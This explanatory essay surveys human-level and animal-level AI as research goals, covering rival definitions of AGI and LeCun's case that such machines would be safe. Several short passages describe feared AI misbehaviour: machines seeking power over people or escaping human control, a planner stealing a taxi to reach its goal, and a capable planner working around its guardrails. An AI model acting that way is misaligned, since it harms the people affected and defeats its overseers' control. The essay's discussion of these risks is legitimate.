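# Human-level and animal-level intelligence as goals for AI research, and whether reaching them would be safe and beneficial

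## The goal and the dispute over it

Human-level AI is a machine that matches people across the range of things they can do or learn to do, from proving a theorem to clearing a dinner table. Animal-level AI is a machine that matches an animal such as a rat or a cat at perceiving, moving, learning and planning in the physical world. Human-level AI has been a goal since the field began. Animal-level AI appeals to researchers who think today's chatbots lack abilities every cat has, and most of them see it as a step towards human-level AI. Authors disagree about which people and tasks "human level" covers.

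Researchers differ more sharply on whether human-level AI is a desirable goal. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and the research programme's best-known defender, thinks that engineers can make such machines safe by design and that the machines would amplify human intelligence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio think that human-level machines could escape human control. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with LeCun for their work on neural networks.

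### From Turing to McCarthy

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing considered the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss, and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine that tries to pass for one, and has to work out which is which. Turing guessed that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. He also hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, and he wanted to try two ways to begin. One was to start with an abstract activity such as chess, and the other was to give a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English as one teaches a child.

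Five years later John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", and three colleagues planned a summer of work on it at Dartmouth College. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The group wanted machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They thought ten men working for two months might make a significant advance on at least one of these. That timetable now looks far too optimistic, but much of the present argument about how fast AI could advance still concerns self-improvement.

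By the 1990s McCarthy thought that many of his colleagues had quietly dropped the goal. In his 1996 paper *From Here to Human-Level AI*, he complained that the demand for useful products had led people to redefine AI so that humans kept the hard part of the job. He thought the hard part was deciding what matters in a situation that nobody has simplified beforehand. His example is an exam question about how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The examiner expects an answer about air pressure, but a student could drop the barometer off the roof and time the fall, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the figure. Grading such answers takes knowledge that no programmer could have listed in advance, and a human-level machine would need that knowledge.

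McCarthy also saw two routes to the goal: researchers could learn how the human intellect works and simulate it, or they could study the problems that arise in the world and write programs that solve them. The second route might produce a machine that matches human performance without working as a human mind does. Turing had already suggested that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He considered this a strong objection to his test, but thought it would not matter if a machine could pass the test anyway.

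That reply is good enough for a test of ability, but it is less reassuring about safety, because two systems with the same exam results may behave quite differently outside the exam. The reply also counts against inferring machine behaviour directly from human psychology, whether the conclusion is that machines will crave power or that they will be kind.

### The terms of the argument

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its objective is the quantity those actions are meant to increase. For a chess program, which is a simple agent, that quantity is the chance of winning. Engineers call the quantity a cost if the agent is meant to reduce it, as with travel time for a route planner.

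A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text. Given "the cat sat on the", it scores every possible continuation and should give "mat" a high score. Companies usually train these models further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT runs on such models.

A world model is the part of a system that predicts what will happen next, including what the system's own actions will cause. If a bottle is knocked off a table, a decent world model predicts a fall and perhaps a splash. It doesn't need to predict each droplet, as LeCun points out in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026). The system can use these predictions to plan. In a talk at Columbia University, reported in Currin's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (2024), LeCun said that a system that can predict the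 outcome of a series of actions can reason about which series to choose.

In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides of a lecture at Harvard, LeCun illustrated how the parts work together with a system planning a trip from an office in New York to Paris. The system's objective is to minimize its distance to Paris. Its world model predicts that going down to the street makes it possible to hail a taxi, that the taxi leads to the airport, and that the airport leads to a flight. The system searches through such sequences for one that reduces the distance.

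Alignment means getting a machine to pursue what its designers or users intend. The same trip shows why this takes work. The traveller cares about more than the distance to Paris, but a planner that considers only distance could choose a plan that includes stealing the taxi. Someone has to write the missing concerns into the objective, or train the machine to respect them, and then check whether that worked. Turing identified part of the difficulty in 1950, when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often have little idea of what is going on inside it.

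### Who holds which view

LeCun is a professor at New York University. In the late 1980s he built the convolutional neural network, a design that phone cameras and medical scanners still use, and he later spent twelve years at Meta. He is the only one of the three laureates who does not worry about machines taking control. He said at Columbia that the main risk is a handful of companies controlling the machines.

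Hinton, of the University of Toronto, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He thinks that systems smarter than people may seek power over people. Bengio, who founded the Mila institute in Montreal, fears machines that act on their own goals. He proposes building a "Scientist AI" instead, which would estimate what is true without having goals about the world.

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of a standard AI textbook, thinks the danger comes from the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective, because people rarely manage to state everything they want. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, wrote with LeCun in 2019 that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He wants AI research to learn from animal brains. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute doubts that current systems understand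 the world as people do. She also finds much of the talk about superintelligence (a machine that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work) confused. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which openly aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that often means human-level AI. He expects enormous benefits from AGI but also takes the risks seriously.

The dispute has become personal. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reports that in November 2026 LeCun accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of exaggerating dangers so that governments would outlaw open models, which anyone can download and run. He compared this to the Ottoman restrictions on printing. Amodei had said in July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on such models. Neither man's motives are evidence of whether AI is dangerous.

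### Two research programmes

Most of the money in the industry backs language models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta enlarge them, train them further on problems with checkable answers, connect them to tools, and expect this path to lead to AGI or beyond. LeCun told his Harvard audience that it could not, and gave a short calculation. Suppose that each token (a word or piece of a word) has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

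P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one per cent per token and an answer of 500 tokens, the formula gives about a 0.7 per cent chance that the whole answer is correct. The arithmetic is right, but it relies on the weak assumptions that errors are independent, occur at a constant rate and cannot be corrected later. According to Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026), current models combine multi-step reasoning with reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and outside tools. These give a model ways to catch and undo mistakes, so the formula does not show that long answers must fail.

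LeCun seems to have softened his position a little. In 2024 he called such models "doomed", but in June 2026, Observer reported, he allowed that better language models could be one path, though a slow one. He still argues that they do not understand the physical world, and cites as evidence the technologies that are still missing, such as domestic robots and cars that can drive themselves anywhere.

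His alternative is a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. He told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, which had spent the year trying to catch up with its rivals on language models. By 19 December he was in talks to raise money for the company, Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. On 10 March 2026 AMI Labs announced that it had raised $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) lists Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office among the backers. Observer called the round the largest seed round (a start-up's first major funding) in European history. Alex LeBrun, who once headed engineering at Meta's AI research laboratory, runs the company from Paris, and LeCun is executive chairman.

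AMI Labs says it aims to build systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are controllable and safe. Its method is to learn world models from cameras and other sensors by predicting abstract representations of a scene instead of every pixel, an approach LeCun calls JEPA. The first uses it intends are industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and health care.

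On 18 November 2026 LeCun, Randall Balestriero and Kerda Varaku posted a preprint, described by Infobae, on what they call counterfactual world models. Their example is a boat that an unknown current pushes off course, and the problem is to work out where it would have ended up in the same current on a different heading. They prove that a world model that learns only from records of what actually happened cannot settle such questions by itself, however much data it has. They therefore combine the model's predictions with what the observed outcome reveals about the current. In four physics simulators, this raised the share of variation that the "what if" predictions accounted for from 38–46 per cent to 86–96 per cent. This helps a planner distinguish a bad decision from bad luck. But the paper had not been peer reviewed, the method works only under certain physical and mathematical conditions,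 and real settings such as kitchens are much messier than simulators.

Groups other than LeCun's are also working on world models. A university institute in Abu Dhabi released one, the open-source PAN 2, a week earlier. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), PAN 2 takes a starting scene and a written description of an action and produces a video of what may follow.

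### The case for safety and benefit

Near the end of the Harvard slides LeCun answers the worried in a few blunt lines. They amount to four claims.

1. Human-level AI would be beneficial. It would amplify human intelligence, as if everyone had a staff of very clever assistants, and the effect on society might be as profound as that of the printing press.
2. Intelligence brings no drive for control. People who fear a takeover project human nature onto machines, and even among humans, LeCun says, intelligence does not go with a desire to dominate.
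3. Engineers can build safety into the objectives. A machine that acts only by searching for plans with low costs can carry guardrails, fixed costs or constraints that rule out harmful plans. Societies already design objectives for people and organisations, LeCun argues, when they make laws.
4. Progress will be slow enough to correct mistakes. Human level is years to decades away, machines at the level of a cat or a dog will come first, and engineers can find faults by trial and error in sealed-off test systems.

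The claims depend on one another. A staff of brilliant assistants is a benefit only while it stays under human direction, so the first claim needs at least some of the others. If the second claim is true, guardrails have to prevent accidents and misjudgements. If it is false, they have to hold against a capable planner that would benefit from getting around them, which is much harder to achieve. The fourth claim provides a fallback in either case, but only if faults become visible while they are still small.

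The first and fourth claims are also partly in tension. LeCun expects AI to accelerate progress, which could include progress in AI research, and people are already trying to use it that way. In December 2026 Inc. Russia reported that Discovery Loop, a start-up that former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean founded with three colleagues in August, had raised $1.2 billion to automate the research cycle, starting with machine learning. Its investors include Hinton and LeCun. The company's software agents propose hypotheses, run experiments and use the results to plan the next ones. There is no evidence so far that they can develop more powerful generations of AI without human help.

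## What human-level intelligence means

LeCun's four claims concern a machine that nobody has built, and people who argue about them often have different machines in mind. Some mean a machine that can do most paid jobs. Others mean one that passes the tests psychologists give to adults, or one that learns new skills as quickly as a person does. A system could meet one of these standards years before another.

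The phrase "human-level" also leaves out most of what a tester would need to know. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much help and effort to allow. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, goes further, arguing that calling a system AGI has no definite meaning until someone states the tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score them, and how much time and computing power to allow. That seems right, but the problem is less serious than it sounds. "Fit for work" also means little until someone names the job, and doctors can still certify that a person is fit for a particular one.

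McCarthy's description of two routes already distinguished matching human performance from working the way a human mind does. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, call the first "human-level" and the second "human-like". The best-known definitions mostly concern human-level intelligence and don't specify how the machine works inside.

Two imaginary machines help to distinguish these definitions. The first, the mathematician, can prove theorems that professors cannot, but it is unable to clear a table. The second, the slow learner, can eventually do anything a person can, but it needs a thousand times as much practice as a child to learn each new skill.

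### Doing the jobs people are paid for

In 2005 the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson suggested replacing Turing's game with an "employment test". According to a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform to pass the test, and researchers can measure progress by the fraction of jobs the machines have mastered. Nilsson's lecture slides list examples of these jobs, including convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer.

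The mathematician cannot do the cleaner's job on that list, so it falls short of full human level however many theorems it proves. The slow learner can pass if it finishes training before it starts work, because employers pay for the finished skill. Its slowness might become a problem later, for example if it works as a hotel receptionist and needs a thousand demonstrations to learn a new booking system.

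Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to make coffee in a randomly chosen home. This test is harder for a machine that learns slowly because, although it involves only one ordinary task, the machine cannot practice in that kitchen beforehand.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI more loosely, in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If most of the value lies in desk work, a system could qualify without doing any physical work. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly gone further and treated AGI as a system that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object in *A Definition of AGI* that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

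Job-based definitions also make forecasts sensitive to wording. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys in which the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than workers is 2047. The experts give even odds of full automation of labour by 2116, 69 years later, although the two descriptions sound almost the same.

### A score over every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that did not mention humans at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

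Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

The terms are easier than they look.

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze, a chess game or a series of coin tosses. It sends the agent observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
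- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros have a very short program. A random string of the same length almost certainly does not.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. It halves with each extra bit, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts 1,024 times less than one that takes 10.

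Some weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data should be preferred. For example, people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

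*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This disagreement matters because different weights could produce different rankings of the same agents.

Legg and Hutter apply their measure to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many. A crude program that records which actions have led to rewards would score higher. For much the same reason, the mathematician's theorems add little to its score. Its failure with the table lowers the score only slightly, because a realistic dining room takes a long program to describe. Most of its score depends on simple puzzles that involve neither mathematics nor housework in the usual sense.

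A slow learner's score depends on when the rewards arrive. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that spends 80 rounds exploring, at 0.2 per round, and then earns 1 every time. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Long practice therefore lowers an agent's score more in environments where the rewards come early than in those where they come late.

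The formula is hard to use on a real system. It doesn't specify which score counts as human level, and Legg and Hutter doubt that people would score especially well, since much of the brain is specialised for processing the human senses. Worse, no program can calculate K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. The definition describes the most extreme form of generality, and it can't be used to determine whether a given chatbot has reached human level.

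### Learning efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence should not be measured by skill alone. Developers can make a system skilled at a task by building in knowledge of it or supplying unlimited training data, but the system may still fail when the task changes. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a stated range of tasks. The measure takes account of the system's initial knowledge, the amount of experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience.

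The slow learner does badly by this standard, however well it eventually performs. The mathematician deserves less credit if it trained on nearly everything mathematicians have published than if it reached the same results from a few textbooks.

A fair comparison with a child is difficult, though, because children do not start from nothing. Chollet draws on a theory in developmental psychology that people are born with the basic assumptions that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, that small quantities can be added and compared, and that space has a certain geometry. He wants tests that rely only on these assumptions, which rules out words, arrows and pictures of cats. He designed his ARC-AGI puzzles to meet this requirement.

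Subasioglu and Subasioglu make a related complaint that ordinary benchmark scores don't show whether a system failed because it lacks the ability or because it never encountered the material. This is a good reason to measure learning separately, but not to ignore skill. A patient needs an accurate diagnosis regardless of how many X-rays the machine studied, and a machine that was inefficient at learning to break into computers can still break into them.

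### Percentiles and profiles

Google DeepMind researchers Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) took a more practical approach in *Levels of AGI*, grading systems on both performance and generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the thresholds. A "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The level below Competent is "Emerging", roughly equal to an unskilled person, and the scheme put the leading systems of about 2024 there. It rates narrow systems separately, so the Go program AlphaGo counts as a narrow Virtuoso.

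The mathematician would earn a high narrow rating. The dirty table would not count against it, because the general category covers non-physical tasks, as *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) makes explicit in its version of the scheme. A system's rating also doesn't depend on how it acquired its abilities, so the slow learner would lose marks only on tasks that involve learning something new.

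Comparing AI with "skilled adults" makes the middle level harder to reach than it looks. If the comparison group for translating Finnish is people who can translate Finnish, and the group for tax law is tax lawyers, then no individual human reaches the median on most tasks, and even a "Competent AGI" would be more versatile than anyone alive. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) attributes to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel the further complaint that the scheme treats generality as either narrow or general, when systems can master anything from a few tasks to a great many.

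A later Google DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), addresses some of this by dropping the single grade. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tasks to machines and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then plotting where each machine falls among the people on each faculty.

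Such a profile could reveal the weaknesses of both imaginary machines. The mathematician might do badly on the movement part of generation, and the slow learner might do badly on learning. But nobody can yet draw the full profile. Burnell and colleagues published only hypothetical examples in March 2026, and they found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

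They also distinguish a system's capabilities, which are what it can do, from its propensities, which are what it tends to do, such as take risks or respect human values. Their taxonomy measures only capabilities, so a machine could match the median person on all ten faculties and still be unsafe.

### What one percentage hides

Hendrycks and colleagues give AI systems a single score. The 33 authors include Bengio and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of language models. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult in cognitive work. Their tests follow Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of work on which test scores rise and fall together. The tests cover ten domains worth ten points each, and a score of 100 per cent counts as AGI.

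| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

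The total rose by 30 points in two years, but the gains were uneven. Ten of those points came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and the scores in three domains did not change.

Very different machines, suited to different jobs, could also score 57 per cent. One that earned 5.7 points in every domain would get the same total as GPT-5 but would be mediocre at everything. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, which the tests check with questions such as what was on yesterday's grocery list.

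The percentage also depends on the weights. If memory storage counted for 20 per cent and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would drop from 57 to about 51. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give zero, because GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest components, which fits multiplication better than the addition they use. They warn that a system with 90 per cent overall and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

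The mathematics domain runs only from arithmetic to calculus, so the mathematician would score no higher for proving a famous conjecture than for a perfect calculus exam. The definition excludes motor skills by design, so if the mathematician also did well in the other nine domains, it would count as AGI without being able to clear the plates from a table. The slow learner would lose no points for its long training, but it would probably lose the ten points for memory storage and the single point for working out an unstated rule from feedback.

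Developers often give a model a very long working text in place of a lasting memory, or let it search for facts it cannot reliably recall. Hendrycks and colleagues regard these as workarounds that create an illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they concede that this is a little like deciding that people become more intelligent when they pick up a calculator. The two groups could therefore judge the same product quite differently.

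### Are people general?

All the definitions modelled on people assume that human intelligence is general. LeCun denies this. He and three co-authors argue the case in five steps in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026).

1. Evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival. They seem general to themselves because they cannot see what they are missing.
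2. A useful definition of AGI has to describe something feasible, must not contradict itself, and must give researchers a way to measure progress.
3. A machine that could do literally anything computable is not feasible. According to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, no single method works best on every problem. And finite energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves nothing for each.
4. Definitions modelled on people contradict themselves, since people are not general. Definitions that list things a machine should do are impossible to assess, because the list never ends.
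5. Researchers should therefore give up AGI as a goal and aim for machines that adapt quickly to useful tasks.

The authors use chess for the first step. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the greatest human player in history, yet a programmer can now write software that beats him without much difficulty. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it. They also mention Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for people is often hard for machines and vice versa.

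The example shows that people are not the best possible chess players, but not that they lack generality. Generality depends on how many different things someone can do, and only secondarily on how well they do them, so a decathlete who loses every event to a specialist is still an all-round athlete. Carlsen learned a game that played no part in human evolution, and he can presumably also drive, cook and follow an argument about AI.

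Demis Hassabis called LeCun "just plain incorrect" in a post on X in December 2025. He thought LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the objection is that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

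The authors reply that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain were roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Neither side chose a very helpful sense of "general". An old home computer with unlimited time and memory could run any program too, and nobody would call it intelligent. Running a program that somebody supplies is much easier than discovering it, so Hassabis's comparison with a Turing machine isn't enough to show that brains are impressive learners.

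The reply has its own weakness, because nearly all possible problems are worthless. For example, there are 1,024 strings of ten zeros and ones, and 2^1,024 ways of sorting them into "yes" and "no". Almost all of those ways have no pattern to learn, so being unable to master them is not a defect in a person or a machine.

Chollet's position is more sensible. He calls human abilities general "only in a limited sense" and compares intelligence with physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for life on the savannah and can also climb Everest and play basketball, but they could not survive on Venus. Goldfeder and colleagues consider limited generality a contradiction in terms, but ordinary language allows it, since a shop can be called a general store without stocking everything.

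### What "No Free Lunch" proves

The theorem itself is correct, and a small example shows why. A machine sees three digits, each 0 or 1, and has to guess a fourth. Any rule it follows will be right on exactly eight of the sixteen possible four-digit strings, because the strings form pairs that differ only in the last digit, and the rule gets one of each pair right. Across all sixteen strings, a rule that predicts patterns will continue therefore does no better than one that predicts they will break.

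This depends on counting all sixteen strings equally, but the world has regularities. Dropped cups fall, and food that was poisonous yesterday is usually poisonous today. A learner that expects such regularities does better across an enormous range of tasks than one that does not. Chollet likewise says that the tasks that matter in this universe do not fit the theorem's even spread over all problems. Legg and Hutter do not assume an even spread either, since they weight simple environments more heavily.

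So the "No Free Lunch" step fails for real-world tasks. The theorem rules out a machine that beats every specialist on every conceivable problem, but a machine could still do well at most of the things people care about. The theorem does show that any learner needs assumptions that suit its surroundings, which is a reason to take LeCun's interest in world models seriously.

The separate argument about finite energy is weaker than it seems, because it relies on every task needing its own share of the energy, and many tasks overlap. Someone who learns arithmetic can use it in carpentry, cooking and accounting without learning it again. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but point out that it can also hurt when they compete for a model's capacity. The effect of breadth therefore has to be measured by experiment. The protein-folding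 program AlphaFold shows that specialisation can work very well, but one such success doesn't show that broad systems will fail.

The infeasibility objection also doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's definition, because they proposed a scale, and an unreachable top doesn't make a scale worse.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a replacement. An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They think self-supervised learning (training on unlabelled data by predicting parts of it from other parts) and world models are promising ways to build it, but they do not insist on any one design.

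The mathematician is not an SAI unless it can learn to clear tables better than a waiter. Whether the slow learner qualifies depends on how speed is measured. It fails if speed means the number of attempts, but it might pass if speed means elapsed time, because a machine practising in a simulator that runs a thousand times faster than real time can get a thousand times as much practice in an afternoon as a child can. Chollet counts experience, so he would still rate it lower. Goldfeder and colleagues write mostly about time and give the difference less attention than it deserves.

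SAI also does not clearly meet its authors' own criteria. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful, but without some list of tasks nobody can measure how fast a system learns them. They raise the same difficulty against definitions based on performance. Their slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. That is reasonable advice for building products, but it is hard to reconcile with a definition on which one intelligence can learn to outdo people at anything they do. Many people use "general intelligence" to mean an ability to learn any human task.

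LeCun's dislike of the term AGI should not reassure anyone who worries about powerful machines, because SAI is a higher standard than human-level intelligence. Humans can persuade, hack and plan campaigns, and an SAI could learn to do all of these better than people.

### Has AGI arrived?

Some researchers think AI has already reached human-level intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI was already here. In 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks wrote in Nature that the evidence for human-level intelligence in current AI was clear. According to Subasioglu and Subasioglu, their argument relies on a series of increasingly demanding performance levels. Chen and his colleagues concede that nobody can explain in detail how the models' abilities arose, but they think performance should decide the matter.

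Subasioglu and Subasioglu disagree for two reasons. The first is that a field that cannot explain its systems' abilities has no principled way to direct its research. This may be true, but by their own distinction it bears on whether the systems are human-like, and Chen and his colleagues claim that they are human-level. The second reason is stronger. A series of tests supports the conclusion only if each test measures the ability it is meant to measure, and some do not. Their example is ARC-AGI-2, the successor to Chollet's original puzzles. Systems that had mastered the first version scored in the low single digits on the second.

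Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent on a private set of ARC-AGI problems that people solve easily. Neither figure describes the systems of late 2026, and scores on a fixed set of puzzles can change a great deal within months. A high score on one version of the test did not carry over to the next, which is better evidence about tests than about the limits of machines.

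Hendrycks and colleagues put GPT-5 at 57 per cent in October 2025 and thought 100 per cent unlikely within a year, because of problems such as memory and hallucination (stating invented facts with confidence). Marcus's 2022 definition of AGI, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to those of human intelligence. Raw scores tend to miss these qualities. A system that solves a hard problem on one attempt and fails on the next would not meet Marcus's definition.

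Aguilera Briones examined how far the answer depends on the definition. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definition, using sources from 2024 and 2025. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. The levels of Morris and colleagues, the psychological tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, and Chollet's learning-efficiency criterion did not. Under the economic definitions, the claim could not be judged without evidence that machines were replacing workers. He chose the definitions and did the scoring himself, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement, but it is consistent with the example of the two imaginary machines.

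For safety, whether a system counts as AGI may matter less than what it can do. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that there is no clear point at which AI becomes AGI, and that governments should watch for systems capable of expert-level virology, highly sophisticated cyberattacks and fully autonomous AI research. A system could have all three abilities and still not qualify as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car.

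## What animal-level intelligence means and why some aim for it first

Folding clothes and driving a car depend on perceiving and moving through the physical world, which animals do very well without language or mathematics. Researchers who aim for animal-level AI can mean any of three things.

Some people have the abilities of a particular species in mind when they talk about animal-level intelligence. A machine with a cat's abilities could judge a jump onto a narrow shelf, find its way home and stalk prey. Others care about how efficiently animals learn, since a cat needs very little practice to cope with a new flat. For many, including LeCun, animal-level AI is mainly a stage on the way to human level. A machine could meet one of these aims and miss the others. The imaginary slow learner, which needs a thousand times as much practice as a child, might eventually do everything a cat does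 without learning as efficiently as one. A robot that matched a cat's abilities perfectly might also bring researchers no closer to human-level AI.

LeCun's company is named after "advanced machine intelligence", by which he means the kind of intelligence found in animals and humans. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he explains that it doesn't have to reach human level, because even nonhuman animals are "really smart". He thinks current systems are far behind these animals in understanding the physical world and in planning.

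### Moravec's paradox

Tasks that people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. This is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Computers overtook the best human chess players in the 1990s, but machines still don't clear most people's dinner tables. LeCun recalls that characters in older science fiction tested a robot's intelligence by asking it to work out an integral, which computers now do routinely.

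Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. He called abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old", and believed it works only with the support of much older, mostly unconscious skills of sensing and moving. Picking up a cup is hard, but people don't notice because their ancestors had been reaching and grasping for millions of years.

A more mundane explanation is that chess and integration have exact rules, so a computer can check its own answers and practise for hours, while handling cups and tablecloths has no such rules. If Moravec is right, engineers have to redo work that took evolution a very long time. If the mundane explanation is right, better simulators and more robot data could close the gap fairly quickly. Both explanations fit the paradox, which summarizes what machines have managed so far and doesn't set a limit on what they can do.

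### Brooks's simple creatures

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, turned the evolutionary explanation into a research plan in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). Most AI programs of the time reasoned about symbols that stood for things such as boxes and bananas. Their designers assumed that some other module would get those symbols from a camera, but Brooks thought that was the hard part.

Brooks argued mainly from the timeline of evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish 550 million years ago, mammals 250 million years ago and humans 2.5 million years ago. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. Because language, reasoning and expert knowledge developed in such a small part of that time, Brooks concluded that they are all fairly simple once a creature can move around in a changing world and sense enough to survive and reproduce. He therefore wanted to build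 complete but simple creatures first and add abilities in layers.

His robot Allen, for example, had three layers of control. The lowest treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, so Allen sat in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then moved away. The second made it wander in a new random direction about every ten seconds, and the third made it head for distant places. Each layer worked without the ones above it. Two smaller robots, Tom and Jerry, avoided obstacles and chased moving objects using a program that fitted on a single chip with 256 logic gates.

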